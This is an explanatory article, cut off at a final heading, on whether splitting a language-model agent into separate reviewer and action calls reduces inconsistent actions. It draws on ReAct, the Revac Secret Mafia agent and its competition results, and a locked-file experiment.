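# Separate reviewer and action stages in language-model agents

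## What is a two-stage agent, and what counts as an inconsistent action?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reads observations, chooses actions and receives their results. Many agents choose each action in a single call to the model, but a two-stage agent uses two. A *reviewer stage* writes an analysis of the situation before any action is proposed, and an *action stage* reads that analysis and produces the action. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes such an agent for the party game Mafia, with the stated aim of limiting hallucinations (invented content) and inconsistent actions. Whether the split can achieve that depends on what the second call changes and on which kind of inconsistency is meant, because the word covers at least four different faults.

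### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent also needs software that turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, written in a fixed machine-readable format. In one example, the call names the tool `shell` and supplies the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

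A call's context is the text that goes into it. In a two-stage agent, the second call has access to the first call's analysis only if the software includes it in the second call's context.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input to the answer. Chain of thought helps with arithmetic and logic puzzles, but the model reasons from what it learned in training, without consulting outside sources, and a fact it makes up early on can carry through to the answer.

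### ReAct, the single-pass design

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts chain of thought inside the agent loop. At step $t$, an ordinary agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of the observations and actions so far, and it draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives each possible action a probability. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only adds to the context from which the model draws its next action.

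The experiments used Google's PaLM-540B with no further training and a few worked examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the test games, against 45% for the best prompt with the thoughts removed. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 40% and 30%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored slightly below plain chain of thought (27.4 against 29.4). Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of runs by hand and attributed 56% of the chain-of-thought failures to hallucination, but none of the failures of ReAct, which worked from real observations. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and included loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions.

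Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance in ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the test tasks, and finds that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts accounts for it. ReAct still became the common starting point, and it is the standard example of a single-pass agent, which writes its reasoning and its action in the same call.

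### The two designs as formulas

Let $o$ stand for everything the agent has in front of it at one step: instructions, history and the newest result. Let $r$ be the reasoning and $a$ the action. A single-pass agent draws both from one call:

$$(r, a) \sim \pi(r, a \mid o)$$

A two-stage agent draws them from two:

$$r \sim \pi_{\text{rev}}(r \mid o), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{act}}(a \mid o, r)$$

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026) define their agent in nearly this form in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, a design proposal from Snap. They argue that conditioning an action on reasoning makes it, by construction, less likely to be impulsive. The formula alone does not ensure this, because it makes $r$ available to the action stage but $\pi_{\text{act}}$ can still give high probability to an action despite the reasons against it in $r$.

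The two designs are also closer than they look. By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution splits into a product:

$$\pi(r, a \mid o) = \pi(r \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, r)$$

A model that writes its reasoning first and its action afterwards already works in this order within one call. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, accordingly describe ReAct itself as a thought policy followed by an action policy, both with the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model). Cao and colleagues likewise note that one model can play both parts, with the surrounding software enforcing the order. So when the same model serves in both stages, a fuller way to write the two-stage design is

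$$r \sim \pi_\theta(r \mid p_{\text{rev}}, o), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid p_{\text{act}}, o, r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and the two $p$'s for the two prompts. The prompt changes between the calls. The context can change too, since the designer decides how much of $o$ reaches the action stage. And $r$ becomes fixed at a different point. In a single call the model goes from reasoning to action whenever it happens to, with no outside check in between. With two calls the software closes the review and can log it, shorten it or choose among several before an action exists. Take these differences away, with one prompt throughout and the full context passed along, and what remains is a single pass with a pause in the middle.

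*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a related result about systems whose "agents" all run on one base model. A single conversation that swaps in each role's prompt at the right moment produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would. The proof assumes that tools behave deterministically, that the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history, and that both versions pick tokens by the same deterministic rule or with the same random numbers. Under these assumptions, both versions give the same model the same prompt and history at every step, so they produce the same output. Describing the stages as two agents therefore adds nothing, but the result doesn't show whether the two prompts are worth having, since the single conversation still switches between them.

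*LRAgent* (2026) describes agents that share one system prompt but differ in weights, because each has its own adapter, a small set of trained parameters on top of a common base model. A plan agent reasons and selects the tool, and an action agent fills in the arguments, so each action is split between two agents. Results from this system are weak evidence about a design in which only the prompts differ.

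The text before an action, such as the review $r$, sharply narrows the agent's choice, and a bad review can do so as well as a good one. Kim and colleagues took an ALFWorld game in which the agent has to heat an apple, paused it when the agent was in front of the open microwave, and inserted different thoughts. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on sensible actions. A suggestion to cool the apple in the microwave, or a remark about having eaten a hotdog that morning, made inappropriate actions more likely. Across 134 games with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the average entropy of the action distribution (a measure of spread that is zero when one action is certain) was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them.

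### Three layouts that people confuse

In the main design covered here, the reviewer stage runs before the action stage. It has no draft action to judge, so it can influence the choice of action but cannot veto it. Once the action stage has written its tool call, the software runs it.

A *pre-execution reviewer* judges a proposed action before it runs. One call proposes $a'$ from $o$, another reads both $o$ and $a'$ and returns a verdict, and the software runs $a'$ only on approval. This reviewer can stop a refund or a deletion, but judging a proposed action is a different task from analysing an open situation, so its results should be considered separately. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also distinguishes "sequential" workflows, in which one step feeds the next, from "evaluator-optimizer" workflows, in which one step criticises what another produced. Fixed rules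 or a classifier can do the checking instead of a language model. Cao and colleagues consider such checks fragile because the designer has to foresee every violation. They prefer to set the probability of forbidden actions to zero while the model is still writing.

Built-in thinking puts the reasoning in a separate field of the same model call. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, thinking blocks come before the visible text and can also appear between tool calls. A developer has far less control over this reasoning than over a separate reviewer stage. The readable part of a block is a summary at most, and on newer models it is empty by default. During a series of tool calls, the developer must send the blocks back unchanged, so they can't correct or replace the reasoning before the action. On models that let the developer force a tool call, the response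 to a forced call starts with the call and contains no thinking block.

The layouts can also be combined. Developers cannot switch thinking off on several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so a two-stage agent on such a model may reason three times per action: in the reviewer call's thinking, in the review itself, and in the action call's thinking. The action call's thinking comes after the review and can reach a different conclusion.

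### Four kinds of inconsistent action

Suppose an online shop has an agent that can look up orders, message customers and issue refunds. Shop policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived 41 days ago, according to the order record.

| Kind of inconsistency | What the action conflicts with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | The agent's own stated reasoning or conclusion | The agent writes that the order is too old for a refund, then issues the refund. |
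| Ungrounded action | Facts the agent has observed | The agent reads 41 days as 14 and issues the refund. |
| Conflict with history | The agent's earlier statements or actions | The agent tells the customer that no refund is possible and, with no new information, issues one two messages later. |
| Run-to-run variation | What the same agent does on another run from the same start | Of ten identical requests, seven end in a refusal and three in a refund. |

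*JFTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of troubleshooting dialogues, contains a real case of reasoning-action mismatch. The model decides in its "think" field to check one possible fault with the user, but its reply presents that fault as the likely cause without asking anything. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sorted agent failures with MAST, a UC Berkeley taxonomy that includes this kind of mismatch, and reports a prevalence of 13.2%. Because the pattern looked similar across three models, the paper attributes it to ReAct, which requires a model to plan and execute at once. This is the best argument for separating the two stages, though the tasks or the grading could also produce similar rates. Grading is a particular concern because in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), apparent mismatch rates of 26.4% and 22.0% fell to 0.7% and 1.8% once the models marked their decision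 with an explicit tag.

**Ungrounded action.** *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinated actions from wrong ones. An agent that clicks a nonexistent button has acted on something it made up, whereas opening the wrong page because it doesn't know the software is a mistake. In one case, an agent has to send a password to Mark Johnson. It fails to switch chats and sends the password to Mike Chen, whose conversation is still on the screen. *MIRAGE-Bench* lists breaches of the task instructions separately, but they count as ungrounded actions here because the formulas above include instructions in $o$. An ungrounded action can still agree fully with the reasoning before it. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), for example, agents moved locked files after the experimenters gave them reasoning written for an unlocked version.

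**Conflict with history.** Zhang and colleagues include repeated steps and ignored outcomes in this category. Kim and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, where an agent searching for a bar of soap takes a soap bottle out of cabinet 1, puts it back, and then tries to go to cabinet 1 to look for the soap. Nothing happens because it is already there, so it tries again. Every thought in this loop matches the action that follows it. Changing course is not in itself a fault. If the shop's agent had learned in the meantime that the kettle was under recall, the late refund would be right.

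**Run-to-run variation.** This fault is invisible in any single transcript. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measures it by running the same model on the same task several times and comparing the tool calls. For two runs with tool sequences $s$ and $s'$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

where the edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. A run that looks up the order and refunds it, set against one that looks up the order and sends a refusal, scores 0.5. Six models ran 19 tasks ten times each, 1,140 runs in all. Tool sequences were fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, while the arguments inside the calls overlapped less, at 0.69. Where tool sequences were most stable the agents got 90.2% of runs right, against 61.2% where they were least stable. Variation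 in arguments did not predict failure. Many of those differences were of the order of "Alice" against "alice", and one should not expect the same indulgence for the amount of a refund.

Yagubyan's argument measure pairs calls by step number, but runs that have already diverged face different situations at the same step. *GraphACM* (2026) therefore compares actions only where two runs have reached an equivalent state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency (whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time) from trajectory consistency (whether it takes a similar route). Repeating one task also doesn't test whether an agent is consistent across tasks. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), Llama-405B scored 0.348 for consistency within a task but only 0.071 overall, so it behaved fairly similarly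 on repeats but had no steady approach across tasks.

### Why one remedy need not fix the others

These inconsistencies arise at different steps. A mismatch is a failure of $\pi(a \mid o, r)$, in which the action departs from the reasoning. An ungrounded action often comes from an earlier error in deriving $r$ from $o$, and an action stage that follows $r$ more closely will then reproduce that error more faithfully. A conflict with history may mean only that the earlier promise was missing from $o$. Better record-keeping would fix that, but a second call that reads the same incomplete record would not.

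*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) scores judgement and action separately, which gives four combinations of right and wrong. On tasks that always require an external tool, the most common error in one Qwen3 model was to judge correctly that it needed the tool and then not call it. This error exceeded the reverse (wrong judgement, right action) by 42.58 percentage points, compared with 1.96 points in the version of the model that reasons first. This is a large drop, but a difference near zero shows only that the two errors are about equally common. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also concludes, from experiments in text-based grid worlds, that some failures come from turning available information into action rather than from a lack of information. When the judgement is wrong and the action is right, a tighter link between reasoning and action would make the agent worse.

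Run-to-run variation is the easiest to misjudge. The spread of an agent's actions over many runs obeys an identity from information theory:

$$H(a \mid o) = H(a \mid o, r) + I(a; r \mid o)$$

The left side is the total spread. On the right, $H(a \mid o, r)$ is the spread that remains once the reasoning is fixed, and $I(a; r \mid o)$ measures how much the action depends on which reasoning the model wrote. The low entropy that Kim and colleagues found with thoughts, 0.30, corresponds to $H(a \mid o, r)$. Each review can almost completely determine the agent's action, and the agent can still refund the kettle in three runs out of ten because the review differed in those three. Making the model always pick its most probable token would remove most of that variation, but if the most probable review gets the delivery date wrong, the shop would then pay the refund every time.

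## How does the Revac game agent use two stages, and what do its results show?

Revac plays Secret Mafia, a text version of the party game Mafia, and it won its division of a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Its first version was little more than a reviewer stage followed by an action stage, which makes it a good example of the design. Its results are weak evidence that the split makes actions more consistent, because its developers never compared it with a version that reviews and acts in one call.

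### One turn of Secret Mafia

Six players each receive a secret role: two are Mafia, one is the Doctor, one is the Detective and two are Villagers. The Mafia know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role. At night the Mafia choose a victim, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Detective finds out which side one player is on. During the day the survivors talk and then vote somebody out. The village wins by removing both Mafia, and the Mafia win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026), the competition's report, explains that players discuss in free text and vote with a bracketed number such as `[3]`.

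On each turn, Revac's reviewer stage reads the game state, including the chat log, the list of living players and the phase. It writes a private analysis with deductions, contradictions between players' claims, and a probability for each player's role. The action stage then reads both the review and the same game state, so it can catch mistakes in the review. It writes a statement, an accusation or a vote, which is the only output the other players see.

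Arya and colleagues give an example from a real match. Player 0 claims to be the Detective and accuses Player 3 of being Mafia. Player 3 also claims to be the Detective and accuses Player 0. Player 4 claims to be the Doctor and to have protected Player 3. Player 5 claims to be the Doctor too, and to have protected himself. Nobody died that night.

There is only one Detective and one Doctor, so each pair of rivals contains a liar. If ordinary Villagers don't lie about their roles, the two liars are the two Mafia, which leaves four possible pairs. Players 3 and 5 can't both be Mafia, because Player 4 would then be the real Doctor, and on the quiet night he could only have saved Player 3 from an attack by Player 3's own side, which the rules forbid. Players 0 and 4 are an unlikely pair, since Player 4 would be vouching for the Detective who had just exposed his partner. So the Mafia are probably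 either 3 and 4, or 0 and 5.

Revac's review identified Players 3 and 4 as the suspects. It treated Player 4's defence of Player 3 as suspiciously convenient and Player 5's self-protection as a plausible explanation for the quiet night. Both conclusions were correct. But an attack on Player 3 that Player 4 blocked would explain the quiet night equally well, so the review depended on a judgement about who gained from each claim. An action stage that follows this review would vote `[3]`. If the review had reached the opposite conclusion, the same action stage would have followed it and voted to eliminate the real Detective. Arya and colleagues report the review's conclusion and the players' true roles in this match, but not Revac's next statement or vote.

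### Memory and tone

The first version of Revac had no lasting memory and made short-sighted decisions. The second, Revac2_1, added a memory module with two parts. *Player profiles* are short texts about each player's claims, votes and apparent consistency. The *Social Alignment Graph* is a network in which each player is a node and each arrow records how one player treated another. A defence gets a positive weight, an accusation a negative one, and a vote a strongly negative one. In the match above, the graph would have a positive arrow from Player 4 to Player 3 and negative arrows both ways between Players 0 and 3. Two players who keep defending each other may be partners, and many negative arrows at one player may mean the village is about to vote out an innocent.

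The final version, Revac_8, added a tone selector between the review and the action. With $m$ for the memory and $k$ for the tone, it works roughly like this:

$$r \sim \pi_{\text{rev}}(r \mid o, m), \qquad k \sim \pi_{\text{tone}}(k \mid o, r), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{act}}(a \mid o, r, k)$$

The tone can be aggressive, to force a suspect into a claim; withdrawn, to deflect suspicion; "logically anchoring", to rally the village around the evidence; or contrarian, to break up a suspicious consensus. In one example, Revac is Mafia but acts flustered and claims to be a villager with no special powers. The claim contradicts its private analysis but is good play. In a game of deception, an agent's actions therefore have to be compared with its plan, because comparing them with its beliefs would count every successful bluff as a fault.

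The extra stage may also create unwanted mismatches between the review and the message. In another match, Player 1 claims to be the Detective and to have caught Player 2. Revac's review supports voting out Player 2 but calls for explanations from two other players before the vote is final. Arya and colleagues also print a message in the anchoring tone that appears to come from the same point in the match. It calls Player 1's check a "confirmed fact", though Player 2 disputes it, and treats all other claims as secondary. Player 2 was in fact Mafia, but if the message and the review belong to the same turn, a cautious analysis became a demand for an immediate vote.

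### First place in the competition

The competition, MindGames Arena, attracted 944 agents from 76 teams across four games. Revac_8 entered the social deduction track, whose only game was Secret Mafia, in the Open (or Unlimited) Division, which had no limit on model size. The organisers ranked agents with TrueSkill, which models each agent's skill as a normal distribution with a starting mean of 25 and standard deviation of 25/3. Both values change after each game according to how surprising the result was.

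| Agent | Rating | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revac_8 (1st) | 13.9 ± 3.3 | 52 | 82.7% |
| CerebrAI, version 25 (2nd) | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 50 | 82.0% |
| CerebrAI, version 14u (3rd) | 4.7 ± 2.8 | 50 | 66.0% |
| Revac2.1 (7th) | 1.7 ± 2.2 | 85 | 62.4% |

Revac_8's lead over the runner-up, with a rating of 13.9 against 7.8, is less decisive than it looks. Revac_8 won 43 of 52 games and the runner-up won 41 of 50, so the gap in ratings comes mostly from whom they played. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 6.1-point difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 4.5$. The difference is about 1.4 times that, which puts the probability that Revac_8 was the stronger agent at about 91%.

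A bigger problem is that invalid actions affected the ratings. In the final round, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid action. Games that ended early because of such errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal eight to twelve. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly reflect which agents survived other agents' errors, and advise against reading them as a measure of skill at deduction.

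Revac2.1 had the reviewer stage, the action stage and the memory, but it finished seventh with a 62.4% win rate, so the two-stage core was not enough to win the competition. The only new part that Arya and colleagues list for Revac_8 is the tone selector. The 20-point difference between the two versions' win rates doesn't measure the tone selector's effect, because they faced different opponents.

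### The 13-case benchmark

Arya and colleagues also built a small test of 13 difficult positions, with rival role claims, nights without a death, and players who make things up. Each answer gets a score for role accuracy and another for reasoning quality. Role accuracy is the share of players whose role the agent identifies correctly. Assigning roles at random in a six-player game would get 28% right on average. For reasoning quality, a separate language model marks the agent's explanation from 0 to 5 on its logic, use of evidence, detection of contradictions and avoidance of hallucination. They rescale this mark to run from 0 to 1 and average it with role accuracy to get the final score.

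| Model | Version | Role accuracy | Reasoning quality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | Revac (two stages) | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| | Revac2.1 (adds memory) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | Revac_8 (adds tone) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | Revac (two stages) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| | Revac2.1 (adds memory) | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | Revac_8 (adds tone) | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
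| Kimi K2 | Revac (two stages) | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| | Revac2.1 (adds memory) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Revac_8 (adds tone) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Memory raised role accuracy for all three models, the most consistent pattern in the table. The change from Revac2.1 to Revac_8 is harder to interpret. The final score fell slightly for two models and rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5-mini, whose role accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.89. The tone selector runs after the review, so it should not affect which roles the review identifies. Either Revac_8 contained other changes or the benchmark is noisy enough for role accuracy to change by 0.15 by chance, which is more than memory added for any model. With 13 cases, a single case can change the average by nearly 0.08. Arya and colleagues describe the benchmark as a snapshot without statistical weight.

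### Does the separation reduce hallucinations and inconsistent actions?

None of Arya and colleagues' results test their claim that separating the stages minimises both faults. Their baseline agent already has two stages, so the table can only show what memory and tone add. The benchmark also scores the review but not the move that follows, so an action stage that ignored every review would get the same score. Hallucination is only one of several criteria that a model judge uses to score the review.

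The competition recorded one kind of faulty action, the invalid move. Its detailed counts cover only the division for small open models, where the Revac team's entry, Revac-online, came fourth. Revac-online forfeited 11 of its 122 games through its own errors, while the three agents above it forfeited 4 of 130, 5 of 132 and none of 106. Forfeits are a poor measure of hallucination, since about 80% of the failures in Secret Mafia were outputs that the game software couldn't read. But the counts provide no evidence that the Revac design prevents bad actions in a small model.

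Another team, Awu, came closer to the missing comparison. (The organisers' appendix lists Awu's system under Phoebus, which is the Revac team's name.) Awu's "status agent" estimates each player's role, and its "action agent" uses that estimate to choose a strategy and then a move. With GPT-5-mini, a single agent with minimal prompts won 15.0% of games, adding hand-written strategy advice raised that to 31.6%, and the two-stage agent won 70.0% without making an invalid move. The percentages are consistent with about 20 games per version, and even with so few, the 38-point gap between the last two versions is unlikely to be luck. However, the two-stage agent also had different instructions, including one to choose a strategy first, so the improvement may not be due to the second model call.

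Analysis before acting has also made agents worse. The team RLGaming gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a step that condenses new statements and writes a one-line guess about each player's role. The model's win rate fell from 25.0% to 16.7%. After the team trained it on games played by a stronger model, it won 45.0% of its games with the same design. The percentages fit runs of 60 games, so the drop may be only five games. But another team, Tungsten, independently found that a memory block made the same model play worse, and Wang and colleagues see a pattern of such additions hurting models that haven't been trained to use them.

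Other entries got some of the supposed benefits of two stages from a single call. Tungsten's basic agent kept revealing that it was Mafia because its reasoning appeared in its public messages. The team had the model put its private reasoning in a marked block and used ordinary software to pass on only the public part. RLGaming's agent for the open division, based on GPT-5-nano, also gave its reasoning and its public action in one structured reply. Its ReAct baseline won 52% of games. The win rate rose to 62% with tidier game summaries, to 70% when the team added explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and to 78% when it added lessons from self-play. Part of Awu's gain could therefore come from writing down who is probably Mafia before acting, rather than from using a second call to act.

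### Earlier agents that separate reasoning from speaking

Researchers had already split reasoning from speech in Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, usually with a specially trained module instead of a reviewer stage. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with three parts. The Listener, a language model, turns each player's speech into a table of claims about who has which role and who did what. The Thinker, trained on human games and then by self-play, chooses the agent's votes and night actions and decides what its next speech should convey. The Presenter, also a language model, writes the speech.

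They compared agents with and without the Thinker in three mixes of models, with about 600 nine-player games for each mix. In the first, GPT-3.5 won 36.7% of games without the Thinker and 47.4% with it. In the second, GPT-4's win rate rose from 37.9% to 41.1%. The agents without the Thinker already summarised each speech before they acted, so the comparison shows the value of a trained decision-maker over a language model's own reasoning, rather than the value of splitting one model's work into two calls.

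The Presenter is more relevant to Revac. Wu and colleagues found that language models often failed to follow the Thinker's instructions, and that even models they had trained for the job made things up. They therefore added a filter, in which the Listener extracts the claims from the draft speech and compares them with the instructions. Claims about the speaker must match exactly. If a draft fails, the Presenter tries again, and if it runs out of attempts, a rule-based speech replaces the draft. These were 2023 models, and newer ones follow instructions better. Still, separating the reasoning from the speech was not enough to keep them consistent without a check on the finished output.

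In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to the split itself. Drawing on Wittgenstein's idea that language, intention and action belong together, they train one model to write its reasoning and then its move or speech. This model won an average of 61% of its games across a set of opponents, against 55% for an agent modelled on Wu and colleagues' design. It won 53 of the 100 games between the two, a margin that could be due to chance. The split agent did well as a villager but poorly as a werewolf, which Ye and colleagues attribute to overaggressive play and contradictions in its policy. It also couldn't take part when they swapped one role for another, because its decision module had learned only the original roles. The two agents differ in training as well as structure, so this comparison, like Awu's, doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

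Most other ablations in this field replace one component with another. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) has a language model propose actions and a trained policy choose among them, and finds that the policy improves both statements and votes. *MultiMind* (2025) keeps its model of the other players' beliefs fixed, compares several planners, and finds that tree search works best. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) moves belief tracking into a probabilistic graph for the game Avalon and leaves only the conversation to the language model. The resulting agent uses a much smaller model than large reasoning models do, but matches or beats them on win rate and on the accuracy and consistency of its beliefs. This is a good reason to keep beliefs outside the model, but an agent can have consistent beliefs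 and still not act on them.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A Werewolf study shows why more wins would not be enough to establish that agents act on the information they are given. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an external record of how likely each player was to hold each role. Over 200 matched pairs of games, the side without werewolves won 39.0% of games with the record and 20.5% without it. Yet the agents' actions agreed with the record only about 21% of the time, and giving it only to the werewolves helped the other side more than giving it only to the other side. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. They also tried forcing agents to follow the record, but rejected that as unreliable.

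To test Revac's claim, one would compare two versions of the agent that differ only in the number of calls. One writes the review and the action together, and the other writes them separately, with the same model, memory, tone selector, instructions and limit on output length. Both should start from the same saved positions, which the competition's public logs could supply. For votes, the mismatch rate over $N$ positions is

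$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq v_i]$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's vote and $v_i$ is the vote that its review supports, in the opinion of a judge who has not seen $a_i$. When the agent is Mafia, the judge would go by the plan in the review, so that a bluff doesn't count as an error. A second measure would check each factual statement in the public messages against the game log, and repeated runs from the same position would show how much the votes vary.

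If the single-call agent contradicted its review in 10% of positions and the two-stage agent in 5%, an experiment would need about 430 positions per version to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if it compared the two versions on the same positions. Full games could follow, since the organisers have released a fixed set of opponents and a schedule of 96 Secret Mafia games. A win rate measured over 96 games has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so these games could confirm an effect as large as Awu's but not a small one.

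## Does reasoning just before an action make the action more consistent?

In controlled tests, a model breaks fewer rules when it reasons immediately before acting than when it answers at once. But in most comparisons so far, repeated runs differ more with reasoning than without it. The two most detailed experiments, one with locked files and one with a small maze, compare reasoning with no reasoning rather than two model calls with one, so they provide only indirect evidence about the two-stage design.

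### The file-lock experiment

For *Computation, Not Memory*, Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi built a miniature file system with three log files and a report. The agent has to move every unlocked log file from the folder `/logs` to `/archive`, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns.

The opening message lists which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it was, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can look this up with a `stat` command, which costs a turn, or work it out: a file that started locked and has flipped once is now unlocked. Every observation and command stays in the prompt, so the information is always there. The main measure is the violation rate,

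$$V = \frac{\text{attempts to move or delete a locked file}}{\text{all attempts to move or delete a file}}$$

where only files still in `/logs` count.

The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both can either reason first or answer directly with the same weights. Mouseli and Moayedi also varied what later prompts kept from earlier turns: the commands alone, the commands with the visible reply text, or everything including the reasoning. This separates two ways in which reasoning could help. Writing it gives the model more computation at the moment of decision, and keeping it gives the model notes to consult later. The two effects are

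$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning, commands kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, commands kept})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasoning, commands kept}) - V(\text{reasoning, everything kept})$$

| Reasons before each command? | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
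| Yes | Commands and reply text | 2.3% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

In the eight-turn runs, generating reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and retaining the reasoning lowered it by another 0.5, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reductions were 10.4 and 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B also did more of the task with reasoning, so inactivity does not explain its lower violation rate. It archived about 1.4 files per episode, against 0.8 without reasoning, and completed the whole task in about three quarters of episodes instead of 44%. Generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 11.5 to 26.4 points across all five Qwen3 sizes in the study, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

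Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the file's latest explicit status in the history was "locked", with no flip since, so the correct status was already in the prompt. Losing track of flips therefore explains few of these errors. The agent had also used `stat` nearly twice as often as the reasoning agents did. Reasoning seems to help an agent not only update its record of each file's status but also apply the rule about which commands are allowed to what it already knows, which is what a reviewer stage is supposed to do.

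The benefit disappeared in one setting. Qwen3-8B-Base, a version without chat training, worked from a plain-text prompt. When the history kept only commands, it broke the rule at almost the same rate with the reasoning step (32.4%) as without it (32.6%), because it had mostly stopped reasoning. In 82% of turns it wrote fewer than 20 characters before the command, presumably because a history of bare commands makes another bare command more likely. The chat-trained Qwen3-8B also mostly stopped reasoning when given the plain-text prompt. A separate reviewer call should be less prone to this fault, since its prompt asks only for an analysis.

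A lock task also suits reasoning because one rule and a few facts determine the right move, whereas customer service is less clear-cut. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) reports a test in which agents that talk to users and call tools had to use a "think" tool before every step. The tool only adds private reasoning text to the context. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, the forced thinking did not consistently improve performance.

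### Old reasoning goes out of date

Keeping earlier reasoning mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven flips, keeping all of it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, while keeping only the reply text had no effect. Earlier reasoning also helped when the model wrote no new reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model redo 400 saved decisions by answering directly, with and without the earlier reasoning in the prompt. Including it cut violations per 100 decisions from 5.25 to 1.25 for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the reduction came from caution. Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 correct moves of log files when it had the earlier reasoning but wrote none of its own, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without the earlier reasoning.

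When the facts change, notes can make the agent do worse than it would without them. The experimenters picked moments at which an earlier note correctly stated whether a file was locked. They then continued the episode in two ways, one in which the background job changed the file's lock and one in which it did not. In 75 cases, the note described the file as unlocked and the job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of these cases when its prompt contained the notes, and in only 10 when it did not.

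They measured the agent's response to the news by comparing the two continuations in each case and scoring whether its behaviour changed in the right direction. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0 means no net response. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 with notes alone and 0.33 when it also reasoned at that step. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11 and 0.31, respectively. These scores include the reverse cases, in which the flip unlocked a file.

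Fresh reasoning therefore still leaves many errors. Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the file's lock state had also changed earlier in the episode, and the reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. The command was consistent with that conclusion. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its position in the sequence ("Event after command 4") cut these errors from 26 to 13 without revealing any lock value. The labels had no clear effect on the agent that didn't reason.

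### What the reasoning has to contain
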